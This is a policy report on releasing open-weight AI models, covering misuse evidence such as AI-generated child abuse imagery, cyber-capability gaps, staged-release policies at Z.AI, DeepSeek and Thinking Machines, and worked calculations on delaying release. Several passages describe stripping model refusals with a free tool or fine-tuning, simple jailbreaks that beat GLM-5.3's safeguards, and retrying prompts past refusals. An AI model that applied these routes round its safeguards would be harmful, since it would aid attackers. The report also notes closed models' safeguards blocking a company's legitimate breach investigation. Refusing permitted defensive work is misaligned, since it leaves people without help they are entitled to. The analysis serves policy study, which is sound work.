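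### Image models and child sexual abuse material

The clearest evidence of harm involves image-generation models. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). On one dark-web forum they found 202 custom models, including some that reproduced the likeness of known victims. The files are small and run offline, so taking them off a website does not remove the copies people already have. A child whose likeness is in such a model remains exposed as long as copies exist, much like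 a patient whose medical file has leaked.

The most quoted figure, the rise in AI-generated videos from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, overstates the overall growth. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024, so the combined total rose by about 15%, and much of the change was a shift from still images to video. The IWF thinks that new open-source video models "may also have contributed", but its counts include material from every kind of AI tool and depend on where analysts look. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

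### Old weights and new tools

Published weights don't change, but better software, search tools and fine-tuning examples can make them more useful to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Outsiders can apply both techniques to weights published years ago.

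The best measurement of this effect is for the removal of refusals. Removing them took some knowledge of how models work internally until late 2025, when a free tool automated the process. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new models a month with refusals removed in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also describes the process as dramatically more accessible.

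The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. The tool's true share may be higher, because some makers don't state their method. Makers also had more models to work on, which could explain part of the increase.

These numbers show that tampering has become easier, but they don't measure whether the resulting models have become more dangerous. To measure that, somebody would have to test the same weights every year with the newest tools, and Garcia and colleagues did not test what the models could do.

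The people in an old dataset similarly become easier to identify as other data accumulate. But a new source of outside information helps an attacker only with the people who appear in it, while a new tool can work on many models at once. One account used the 2025 tool on 72 model families in 79 days.

Models also go out of date, which offsets some of the danger. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill at release, and better tools raise its score to 55 two years later. If a newer open-weight model scores 70 by then, an attacker gains little from the old one, even though it is more dangerous than it was at release. Companies may also have fixed the flaws that a model scoring 55 can find.

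### Benefits of open weights

Much of what researchers know about tampering comes from models they could download, including the Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the most capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that some of the institute's own research requires weights. Safeguards can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce.

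Running a model locally has a direct benefit for privacy. A clinic that wants an AI model to summarize its patients' notes can run one on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the records to another company or rely on anonymization to protect them on the way. Open-weight models are also often cheaper, for attackers as well as other users. When AISI compared costs on tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at the developers' advertised prices, although actual costs vary with the company that hosts an open model.

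Weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, just as Narayanan and Shmatikov could check Netflix's claims about its data. But finding where a model's bias came from usually also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights spread power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say to all its users, while people who have a model's weights can decide for themselves. The same freedom lets them remove refusals, so a developer can't easily allow other changes without allowing that one too.

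Open weights have a more limited effect on market power. They help companies that build applications, but training a large model still costs millions of dollars, and a few firms dominate the market for specialized chips. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin accepts that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, but argues that an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones and give the US less influence over their safety.

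The evidence for these benefits is about as weak as the evidence for harm. Hugging Face hosts 2 million models, which shows that many people want to share and modify models but doesn't show how much good comes of it.

### What a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model's ability to give dangerous information is not enough to show that publishing the model is risky, since the same information may be on Wikipedia. They ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. Critics of re-identification research similarly ask how many people an attacker has actually identified, not just how many have unique records in a file.

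Their framework for assessing a particular kind of misuse has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

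They applied it to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. They stressed that the dangers described in those six might still be real, but the studies had not shown that open weights increase them. They then worked through two cases and reached opposite results.

| | Searching for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
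| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use photo editing and face-swapping |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws | Platforms remove images, but copies spread in private channels |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Non-experts can target a specific person, with documented victims |
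| New defences | AI can help defenders too | Difficult, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The second result suggests the framework does more than defend their employers. The IWF's later findings on child abuse material, a closely related misuse, also fit the framework well.

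The judgement on software flaws needs to be reconsidered because it rested on two assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated openly. They assumed that defenders would continue to have access to better tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between them.

### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

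AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks on specific skills, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so they were easier to attack than well-protected real ones. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

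Even when open models are only a short time behind closed ones, the difference in ability can be large. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were a large step forward, and AISI warns that its estimate of the delay does not predict when open models will match them. The Decoder reports that in a later British and American test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short tasks were at expert level, so AISI may have missed a gap that is widest on the hardest work.

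The estimate weakens the assumption that defenders will have better tools than attackers. Defenders are still ahead, but perhaps for only a few months before attackers get similar abilities without the monitoring that comes with a closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusals.

The estimate also shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. A new open model may add little to what the best existing open model offers, but a great deal to what attackers could download in early 2024. Compared with a closed model of similar ability, it gives people the same skills in a form that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

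The last comparison captures the gradual increase that Bengio and colleagues warn about. Developers miss this increase if each of them uses the latest open model as a baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a given date, would at least make the total increase visible.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

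### Misuse that leaves no trace

A company that runs a closed model can search its records for signs of misuse. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers or rented servers, the developer normally can't see what they do with it. The counts by Garcia and colleagues include only public files and programs, so they leave out a criminal who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the result private. They also leave out private uses that are beneficial, such as a hospital running an open model on patient records.

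Even when a crime becomes public, investigators may not know whether the criminal used a model, or which one. Suppose each serious misuse has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public and being traced to a particular model. If there have been 20 misuses, the chance that none has been reported in this way is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 misuses, it is 0.6%. Under this assumption, a lack of reports is fairly good evidence that serious misuse is not common. It is much weaker evidence that serious misuse has never happened, and a single case of something like a biological attack could be a catastrophe.

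## Release policies: staged and conditional opening of weights

A developer that can't monitor or withdraw its weights after publishing them has most of its influence beforehand. In 2026 several developers of open-weight models wrote policies for when to publish a model at once, open it gradually or hold it back. According to Claim 4, a move to controlled access should follow when a protection fails. These developers have moved only part of the way, and mainly because their models became more capable.

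In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides at each step whether to go further. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published the smallest version in February and larger ones over the next nine months. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had released a copy they had trained themselves.

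Meta released LLaMA under controlled access in February 2023, sending the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. UK Biobank closed its platform after its leak, but Meta made the next version of the model, Llama 2, available to almost everyone that July.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could test the model in controlled settings. "We are therefore taking a staged approach to release," the company wrote in a statement that traeai reproduces, citing "clear dual-use risks". Dual-use skills help both attackers and defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel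 Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights.

Z.AI was reacting to a jump in hacking skill. On a test of 869 tasks that require a working attack on a software flaw, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published in June, solved 39, and the best closed model in the comparison solved 293. Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the new skill "emergent" and says it developed "faster than we expected". That makes it sound more accidental than it was. Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the company must have expected the skill to improve, even if the speed surprised it.

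The two models also share the same base, so the whole improvement came from further training. Anyone with similar skill and computing power could have started from the GLM-5.2 weights, which were already public. Few outsiders have Z.AI's resources, but this is an example of old weights turning out to be more dangerous than tests at release suggested.

Z.AI said it would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The results appear to have been poor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and reports that the same attacks failed on its own models. Even much better safeguards would have given little protection, though, since fine-tuning can remove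 them.

Giving defenders time to fix flaws was probably worth more. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI opened a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 open-source projects. It had evidently found these before the two weeks began, so it could have started warning the projects earlier too.

Z.AI also fixed the length of the delay in advance. Tse and colleagues correctly write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they leave out that it had announced the release date before the outside partners finished testing. A real condition would have allowed for bad test results. Z.AI staff did some of the work on the framework, so their account is the company's description of its own conduct.

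By early September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the previous month and 37 repackaged versions. Some of those downloads were probably automated repeats, but the model clearly could not be recalled. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model as of 6 October. Blanco (2026) cites this in *GLM-5.3* as evidence against banning open models. It is mildly reassuring, but it covers only five or six weeks.

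### Evidence for each step

Thinking Machines published its policy two weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement. Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Access might begin with a small group who can only send requests to the model, widen to monitored public use and eventually reach open weights. Thinking Machines gives each stage a purpose:

- Defenders get early access so they can find weaknesses in their own systems and patch them.
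- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers can look inside the model to study how its safeguards fail.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer what people try to misuse the model for while it can still intervene.

A staged release may stop before the weights are opened, and a model held back now may become safe enough to open later if defences improve. For Inkling, the company mainly considered marginal risk.

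The rule doesn't yet specify what evidence would justify the next stage or what finding would stop a release, so a cautious developer and a careless one could both say they were following it. Thinking Machines acknowledges these gaps and promises a fuller framework. It also has a commercial reason to like intermediate stages, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

The company suspects that some dangerous skills appear only if a developer trains for them, and it criticizes researchers who treat hacking tests as another score to raise. GLM-5.3 fits that suspicion fairly well. If Z.AI had trained it less on finding vulnerabilities, it might have been a good programming model that needed no special release plan. But programming and hacking overlap so much that nobody knows how far a developer can separate them.

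### Lower thresholds for open weights

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 gives more definite instructions. It sorts each model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that somebody has stripped or maliciously fine-tuned | Full open weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
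| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Staged release, vetted access, or a hosted service while the developer decides about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

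Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Their framework gives no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose a developer rates hacking skill from 0 to 100 and accepts up to 70 in a hosted model, because it can monitor users and ban them. If an attacker could add 15 points to a published model by fine-tuning, the limit at release would be 55. That limit should be lower still because nobody will be monitoring the published model's users.

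A developer must apply this adjustment only once. The framework also calls for tests on versions the developer has fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. The result of such a test would already include the 15 points in this example, so the developer should compare it with 70 minus the deduction for missing monitoring. Subtracting the 15 points again would hold back models that meet the original standard.

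The framework's other main idea is that the limit depends on the world as well as the model. It compares the danger, which depends on what the model can do, who might use it and in what setting, with society's ability to withstand the harm. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year. The comparison is sensible but very hard to measure, and Tse and colleagues leave it to an overall judgement. It is also unclear whose resilience should count, because weights reach every country at once, including those whose hospitals and power companies are slowest to install patches.

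### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it ranks each model separately in each area by comparison with other companies' models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight model in a reference set. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
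- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds that open-weight model but is below the frontier, meaning the most capable models anywhere. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to unacceptable harm, prefer safeguards that still work after release, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin, a recorded distance between the remaining risk and the company's red line.

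If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The company says it remains committed to open weights.

This is a significant commitment from a company that used to publish its best models routinely, and staff can apply the tiers without agreeing on an absolute measure of danger. However, the tiers move whenever a competitor publishes a more capable model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some dangerous skill, the frontier is at 80, and DeepSeek has a model at 65, which puts it in L2. If another company then publishes weights that score 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek requires its staff to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk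 as well as its marginal one, which could reveal this shift, but the record doesn't change the tier.

A model's tier also depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for the best closed model in Z.AI's comparison. On the 869 attack tasks, it solved fewer than half as many as the best closed model. If DeepSeek applied its tiers to GLM-5.3 with those closed models as the frontier, the first test would put it in L3 and the second in L2. A company under pressure to publish could find a reason to use the second test.

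DeepSeek runs its tests without service-level safeguards for every model it may publish (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). This reproduces the conditions of an ordinary user who downloads the weights, but not those of an attacker, who would also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

Outsiders will struggle to check the safety margin because DeepSeek records it internally. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including product and operations staff, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will enforce such promises strictly when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with every release that summarizes the test results and gives the reasons for publishing, which would at least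 let outsiders notice when those reasons are weak.

### Options between closed and open

These policies all rely on forms of access that fall between a closed service and open weights, and most have a counterpart in data sharing.

| Access to the model | Closest form of data access | What the developer can still revoke | What users lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored interface: users send requests and receive answers | Query server | Any account, and the model itself | Privacy from the developer, a version that stays the same, and any view of the internals |
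| Hosted fine-tuning: users also train their own versions on the developer's computers | Query server that also accepts custom analyses | Any account, and the versions users have trained | Most of the same things, although they can adapt the model |
| Vetted access to weights: approved researchers study them on the developer's computers | Secure environment | Any login, and the tools available | Independence, since the developer decides who qualifies and what they may take out |
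| Gated download: approved users receive a copy | Download under a data-use agreement | Permission to use the model, and future downloads, but not existing copies | Anonymity, and the right to share or sometimes to publish their changes |
| Open download | Publication | Only the developer's own download page | Very little, but they must run the model themselves or pay somebody to |

As with data, the biggest change comes when a copy leaves the holder's computers. LLaMA was a gated download, and only one recipient had to break the rules for the weights to leak. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Checking applicants more carefully lowers the risk from each recipient, but the total risk grows quickly with the number of recipients.

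A secure environment should protect weights better than records, because large models take longer to remove. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. If researchers could export at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about two years to remove the whole file. Half a million patients' diagnoses, however, can fit in a spreadsheet that looks like an ordinary result. A simple size limit therefore protects weights fairly well, although some research on a model's internals also produces very large files.

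Hosted services leak through their answers. An attacker can reconstruct records from a query server's answers, and can similarly use enough of a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, copying some of its abilities without access to the weights. Hosted fine-tuning also lets users train away refusals, as Tse and colleagues point out, but the developer can inspect the training examples and delete the resulting model. Neither is possible once a user has downloaded the weights.

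### What a delay buys

Data and model weights differ most clearly in what delaying their release achieves. A patient can move to another postcode, but he can't change his birth year or his genome. If a hospital delays publishing his record by a year, he will be just as easy to identify, and probably easier. Delaying a model's release, however, can allow time to fix software flaws that the model would exploit.

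Anthropic used this argument for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to trusted organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch and the owners of each machine have to install it. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month, 71% are still open to attack after two weeks and about 3% after five months. By this rough estimate, Z.AI's delay was long enough to warn the maintainers of the most exposed projects but much too short for most users to benefit.

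A delay helps only if defenders can use the model, or an equally good one, in the meantime. Otherwise, they would start work on the same day as the attackers. Thinking Machines acknowledges the resulting tension, since every defender who gets access could also misuse or leak the model.

How much society can adapt during a delay varies greatly with the danger. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for hazardous sequences, which Tse and colleagues give as one way to become more resilient, but laws, laboratories and vaccine factories take years to change. For sexual images of real children, waiting does almost nothing, because a child's face, like a birth date, can't be changed. Gaining time to adapt is therefore a strong reason for staged release in cybersecurity, a moderate one in biology and a poor one for image models.

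### Other developers' releases

A hospital that withholds its records protects its patients even if every other hospital publishes, because the other releases may add auxiliary information but don't contain those patients' diagnoses. A developer that withholds its model's weights can't be sure of preventing misuse, because an attacker who wants help with hacking can use any other model capable of providing it.

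The months that Anthropic gained with Mythos Preview ended when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. The timing fits the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured, which is a rough limit on how much time a leading closed developer can gain by itself.

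Withholding weights can stop being useful sooner for an open-weight developer. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 80% on CyberGym, so even permanently withholding GLM-5.3 would have denied attackers little of the skill that CyberGym measures. GLM-5.3's improvement over Z.AI's previous model was much larger in building complete attacks, and a longer delay would have mattered mostly for that ability.

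Holding back weights for a few months is worthwhile even if a competitor then publishes, because defenders can use the time to patch the worst flaws. And if every developer expects the others to publish anyway, that expectation can come true only because they all share it. Common rules would help, and the policies of Z.AI and DeepSeek are now somewhat alike. But under DeepSeek's tiers, a single competitor that ignores the rules would make it easier for DeepSeek to publish as well.

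### Openness and the choice of who is trusted

In July 2026, Nvidia and other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. Tse and colleagues cite it for the argument that open weights help defenders, who can adapt a model, run it on their own computers and respond to an attack without depending on a few closed providers. Nvidia sells the processors needed to run these models, so it gains from their wide use whether or not the argument is right.

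After a breach that involved OpenAI's models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation. The safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. This example supports open release, because a defender often has to ask the same questions as an attacker, and a company responding to a break-in can't wait for a competitor to approve its application for access.

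Controlled access also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and contrasts these lasting restrictions with Z.AI's temporary one. Large companies with established security teams are likely to qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a small bank in a country the developer doesn't serve, may not. Approved partners learn about flaws first, which gives them a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one.

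This objection is strong against permanent restrictions but fairly weak against a delay of weeks or months. Open weights also spread power less evenly than this objection implies. Holding GLM-5.3's 750 gigabytes of weights in memory takes at least ten 80-gigabyte processors, so most people would use the model through a hosting company, which can monitor them and close their accounts. They could still choose among several hosts, whereas users of a closed model depend on its developer.

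Developers could reduce the problem without publishing earlier. They could state in advance who qualifies for vetted access, let applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and admit volunteers as well as large firms. Z.AI's offer to scan open-source code for project maintainers helps somewhat, because the maintainers get the results without needing the weights or the hardware.

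## A worked calculation: release now, wait, or keep access controlled

Users lose something for as long as a release is delayed or access is controlled, so a developer needs a way to judge when waiting is worth that loss. Economists began studying this kind of choice in the 1970s, mostly about forests and other natural areas.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland this year or next year. It knows what the crops will be worth, but not whether the forest contains plants with medical uses. If it waits, it can still clear the forest next year, but if it clears the forest now, it can't undo that. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that if the government will know more by next year, keeping the forest has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves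 out. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests to show that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. It depends on learning as well as irreversibility, so delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) also stresses that an irreversible step can still be the right one. The theory is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a file. For choices of degree, such as how much forest to clear, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews a long dispute and argues that exceptions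 are probably unimportant in practice.

Several economists have applied these ideas to AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if people learn about its risks over time. There is much less work on publishing weights, and it is newer.

### An example with two periods

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has a finished model that people will use for two periods of six months each.

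- Open weights bring society a benefit of 10 per period.
- Controlled access keeps 70% of that, or 7 per period.
- There is a 10% chance that the safeguards will fail harmfully. This costs 50 if the weights are public, whether the developer published them in the first period or the second.
- Tests during the first period show for certain whether the model is harmful.

Failing harmfully means more than somebody removing the model's refusals, which is close to certain. The stripped model must also cause serious harm.

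| Plan | Model is safe (90%) | Model is harmful (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 20 | −30 | 15 |
| Controlled access throughout | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 17 | 14 | 16.7 |

A developer that waits offers controlled access in the first period, which is worth 7. In the second period, it publishes the model if it is safe (a 90% chance of 10, worth 9) or keeps access controlled if it is harmful (a 10% chance of 7, worth 0.7).

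Waiting is the best of the three options. Compared with immediate release, it gives up 3 in the first period and 0.3 on average in the second, but avoids an expected loss of 5, for a net gain of 1.7. If the developer considered only "open" and "never", it would publish, because "open" is worth 15 and "never" is worth 14.

Fisher and Hanemann describe how to correct the simple comparison by taxing the irreversible option by the value of the coming information. Here the information raises the value of holding back from 14 to 16.7, so the tax is 2.7. Subtracting it lowers the value of release to 12.3, which is less than the original 14 for holding back.

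The best option depends on the chance of harm. Below about 6.4%, the developer should release immediately, because harm is too unlikely to justify the delay. Above that, waiting is best. A developer that considered only immediate release and permanent control would choose release up to 12% and permanent control beyond it. Waiting is better than permanent control because a developer that waits can still decide never to publish.

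The developer must be willing to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies companies adopting AI, cites an earlier warning that a decision taken in steps has option value only if the later step involves a meaningful choice. Z.AI gave up much of this value by setting GLM-5.3's publication date in advance.

### Tests that miss harmful models

Suppose the tests catch only half of harmful models, and the developer publishes anything that passes. A harmful model that the tests catch still yields 7 in the second period, but one they miss yields 10 − 50 = −40. The average for harmful models falls from 7 to −16.5, and the value of waiting falls to 14.35, so releasing now, at 15, becomes the best plan.

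If the tests catch a share s of harmful models, waiting is worth 12 + 4.7s, which equals 15 when s is about 64%. Worse tests make the delay less useful but don't make immediate release any safer.

The anonymization cases give little confidence that tests would reach the 64% break-even point. There are six cases, counting the five re-identified datasets and the NIH's pooled genetic results. Tests using attacks known before release would have exposed three or four of them (the AOL logs, the taxi numbers, the Australian records and perhaps the Massachusetts records). That is 50% to 67%, a range that includes the break-even point. Six famous cases can't establish a real rate, but they show that a test at release can miss the technique that matters later. The first tests of TAR also missed attacks that worked.

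Waiting also teaches a developer nothing unless somebody looks for problems in the meantime, as Australia's health department found with its encryption.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can gather without taking the irreversible step from information that comes only from taking it. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. The case for some early action is stronger when information comes only from acting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the same argument about AI. If harms appear only in real use and adoption is reversible, fast adoption is often the best way to find them, but if adoption is irreversible, a limited start may be better.

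Open weights involve both kinds of information. A developer can pay skilled outsiders to fine-tune the model on its own computers, and controlled access shows what users try to do. Neither would necessarily reveal what thousands of strangers will build once they have the weights, such as the custom image models that the IWF found. A developer can make a limited start by publishing a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but this works poorly for abilities that only the larger model has.

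### Harm that is already possible

The second variation concerns marginal risk. Suppose other available models already make 70% of the harm possible, so that publishing adds a harm of 15 instead of 50. Releasing now is then worth 20 − 1.5 = 18.5. Waiting is still worth 16.7, because a developer with perfect tests never publishes a harmful model. Releasing now is better whenever the added harm is below 33, which is when other models already make more than 34% of the harm possible.

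Data holders rarely get such a large discount, although the NIH's pooled results were a partial exception. Models often have close substitutes, as gpt-oss did.

A single figure of 70%, however, doesn't show how users differ. A state agency may gain almost nothing from a release that gives a small-time criminal a new ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the closest existing model of this decision, models how long each group of users would need to find a substitute if the developer withheld the weights. With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have one after a year. Publishing would therefore help the remaining 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders. It would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to look for a substitute.

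Commey's starting assumptions produce the same ranking as the example, with a delay followed by release first, immediate release with safeguards second and permanent control third. But under those assumptions, the delay is valuable mainly because it gives defenders a head start, not because the developer learns something.

The order also changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44%, delay in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. The share for permanent control rose to 32% when the assumptions could vary more widely and fell to 8% when the range was narrower. These shares are not probabilities, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defenders.

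### The benefit of controlled access and the chance of failure

In the example, waiting beats immediate release only if controlled access keeps at least about 55% of the benefit of openness. UK Biobank's closure shows that this share can suddenly fall to almost nothing. Nobody has measured the share for a typical dataset or model, and it probably varies a lot. Under controlled access, a company that only needs answers from a model may lose little of the benefit, while a scientist studying the model's internals may lose nearly all of it.

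The 10% chance of failure has even less support, since the famous cases of failed anonymization don't give a rate. A developer might honestly estimate the chance at 5% or at 10%, and in this example that difference changes the better choice from releasing now to waiting.

### False alarms, leaks and rivals

The example assumes that tests never flag a safe model as harmful. If they wrongly flagged one safe model in five, the value of waiting would fall from 16.7 to 16.16, and waiting would still be the best option. The loss from a false alarm is only 3, the benefit forgone by keeping a safe model controlled for the second period, while the loss from missing a harmful model is 47. A developer with these numbers should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

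Weights can also leak under controlled access, as LLaMA's did. A 20% chance of a leak lowers the value of waiting by another 1 (20% times the 10% chance of a loss of 50), to 15.7. A 34% chance would eliminate the advantage of waiting.

Rivals' releases are harder to include because they affect both the harm and the value of a delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) treats early access for defenders as a race between patching and attack, and finds that early access beats both immediate release and withholding. In this race, attackers stay a generation behind for the whole delay. The estimates of the models' abilities come from a panel of language models, so the paper's numbers are fairly speculative.

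Commey drops the assumption that attackers stay behind. If defenders put protection in place at an average rate of d per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of a, the chance that a given defender is ready before both the attackers and a public release after t years is

d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Suppose each side needs five months on average, so both rates are 2.4 per year. A two-week delay gives the defender an 8% chance of being ready first, and a six-month delay gives 45%. No delay can raise the chance above 50%, because half the time the attackers find a substitute first. This is a reason to spend money on faster patching as well as on longer delays.

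### Who bears the harm, and how large it could be

The example counts benefits and harms to everyone, but a developer may not. A developer that counted all the benefits but only a fifth of the harm would value releasing now at 19, and would publish even though waiting is better for society. Conversely, Commey points out that a company that sells access has a reason to keep a safe model closed.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should handle a company that cares too little about harm. It recommends a cap on how fast the company can scale up the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It proves that, in its model, this gives the best worst-case result, even when the company knows more than the regulator. Such a cap suits a hosted service, whose developer can add users gradually, but is harder to apply to weights because publishing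 them gives everyone access at once.

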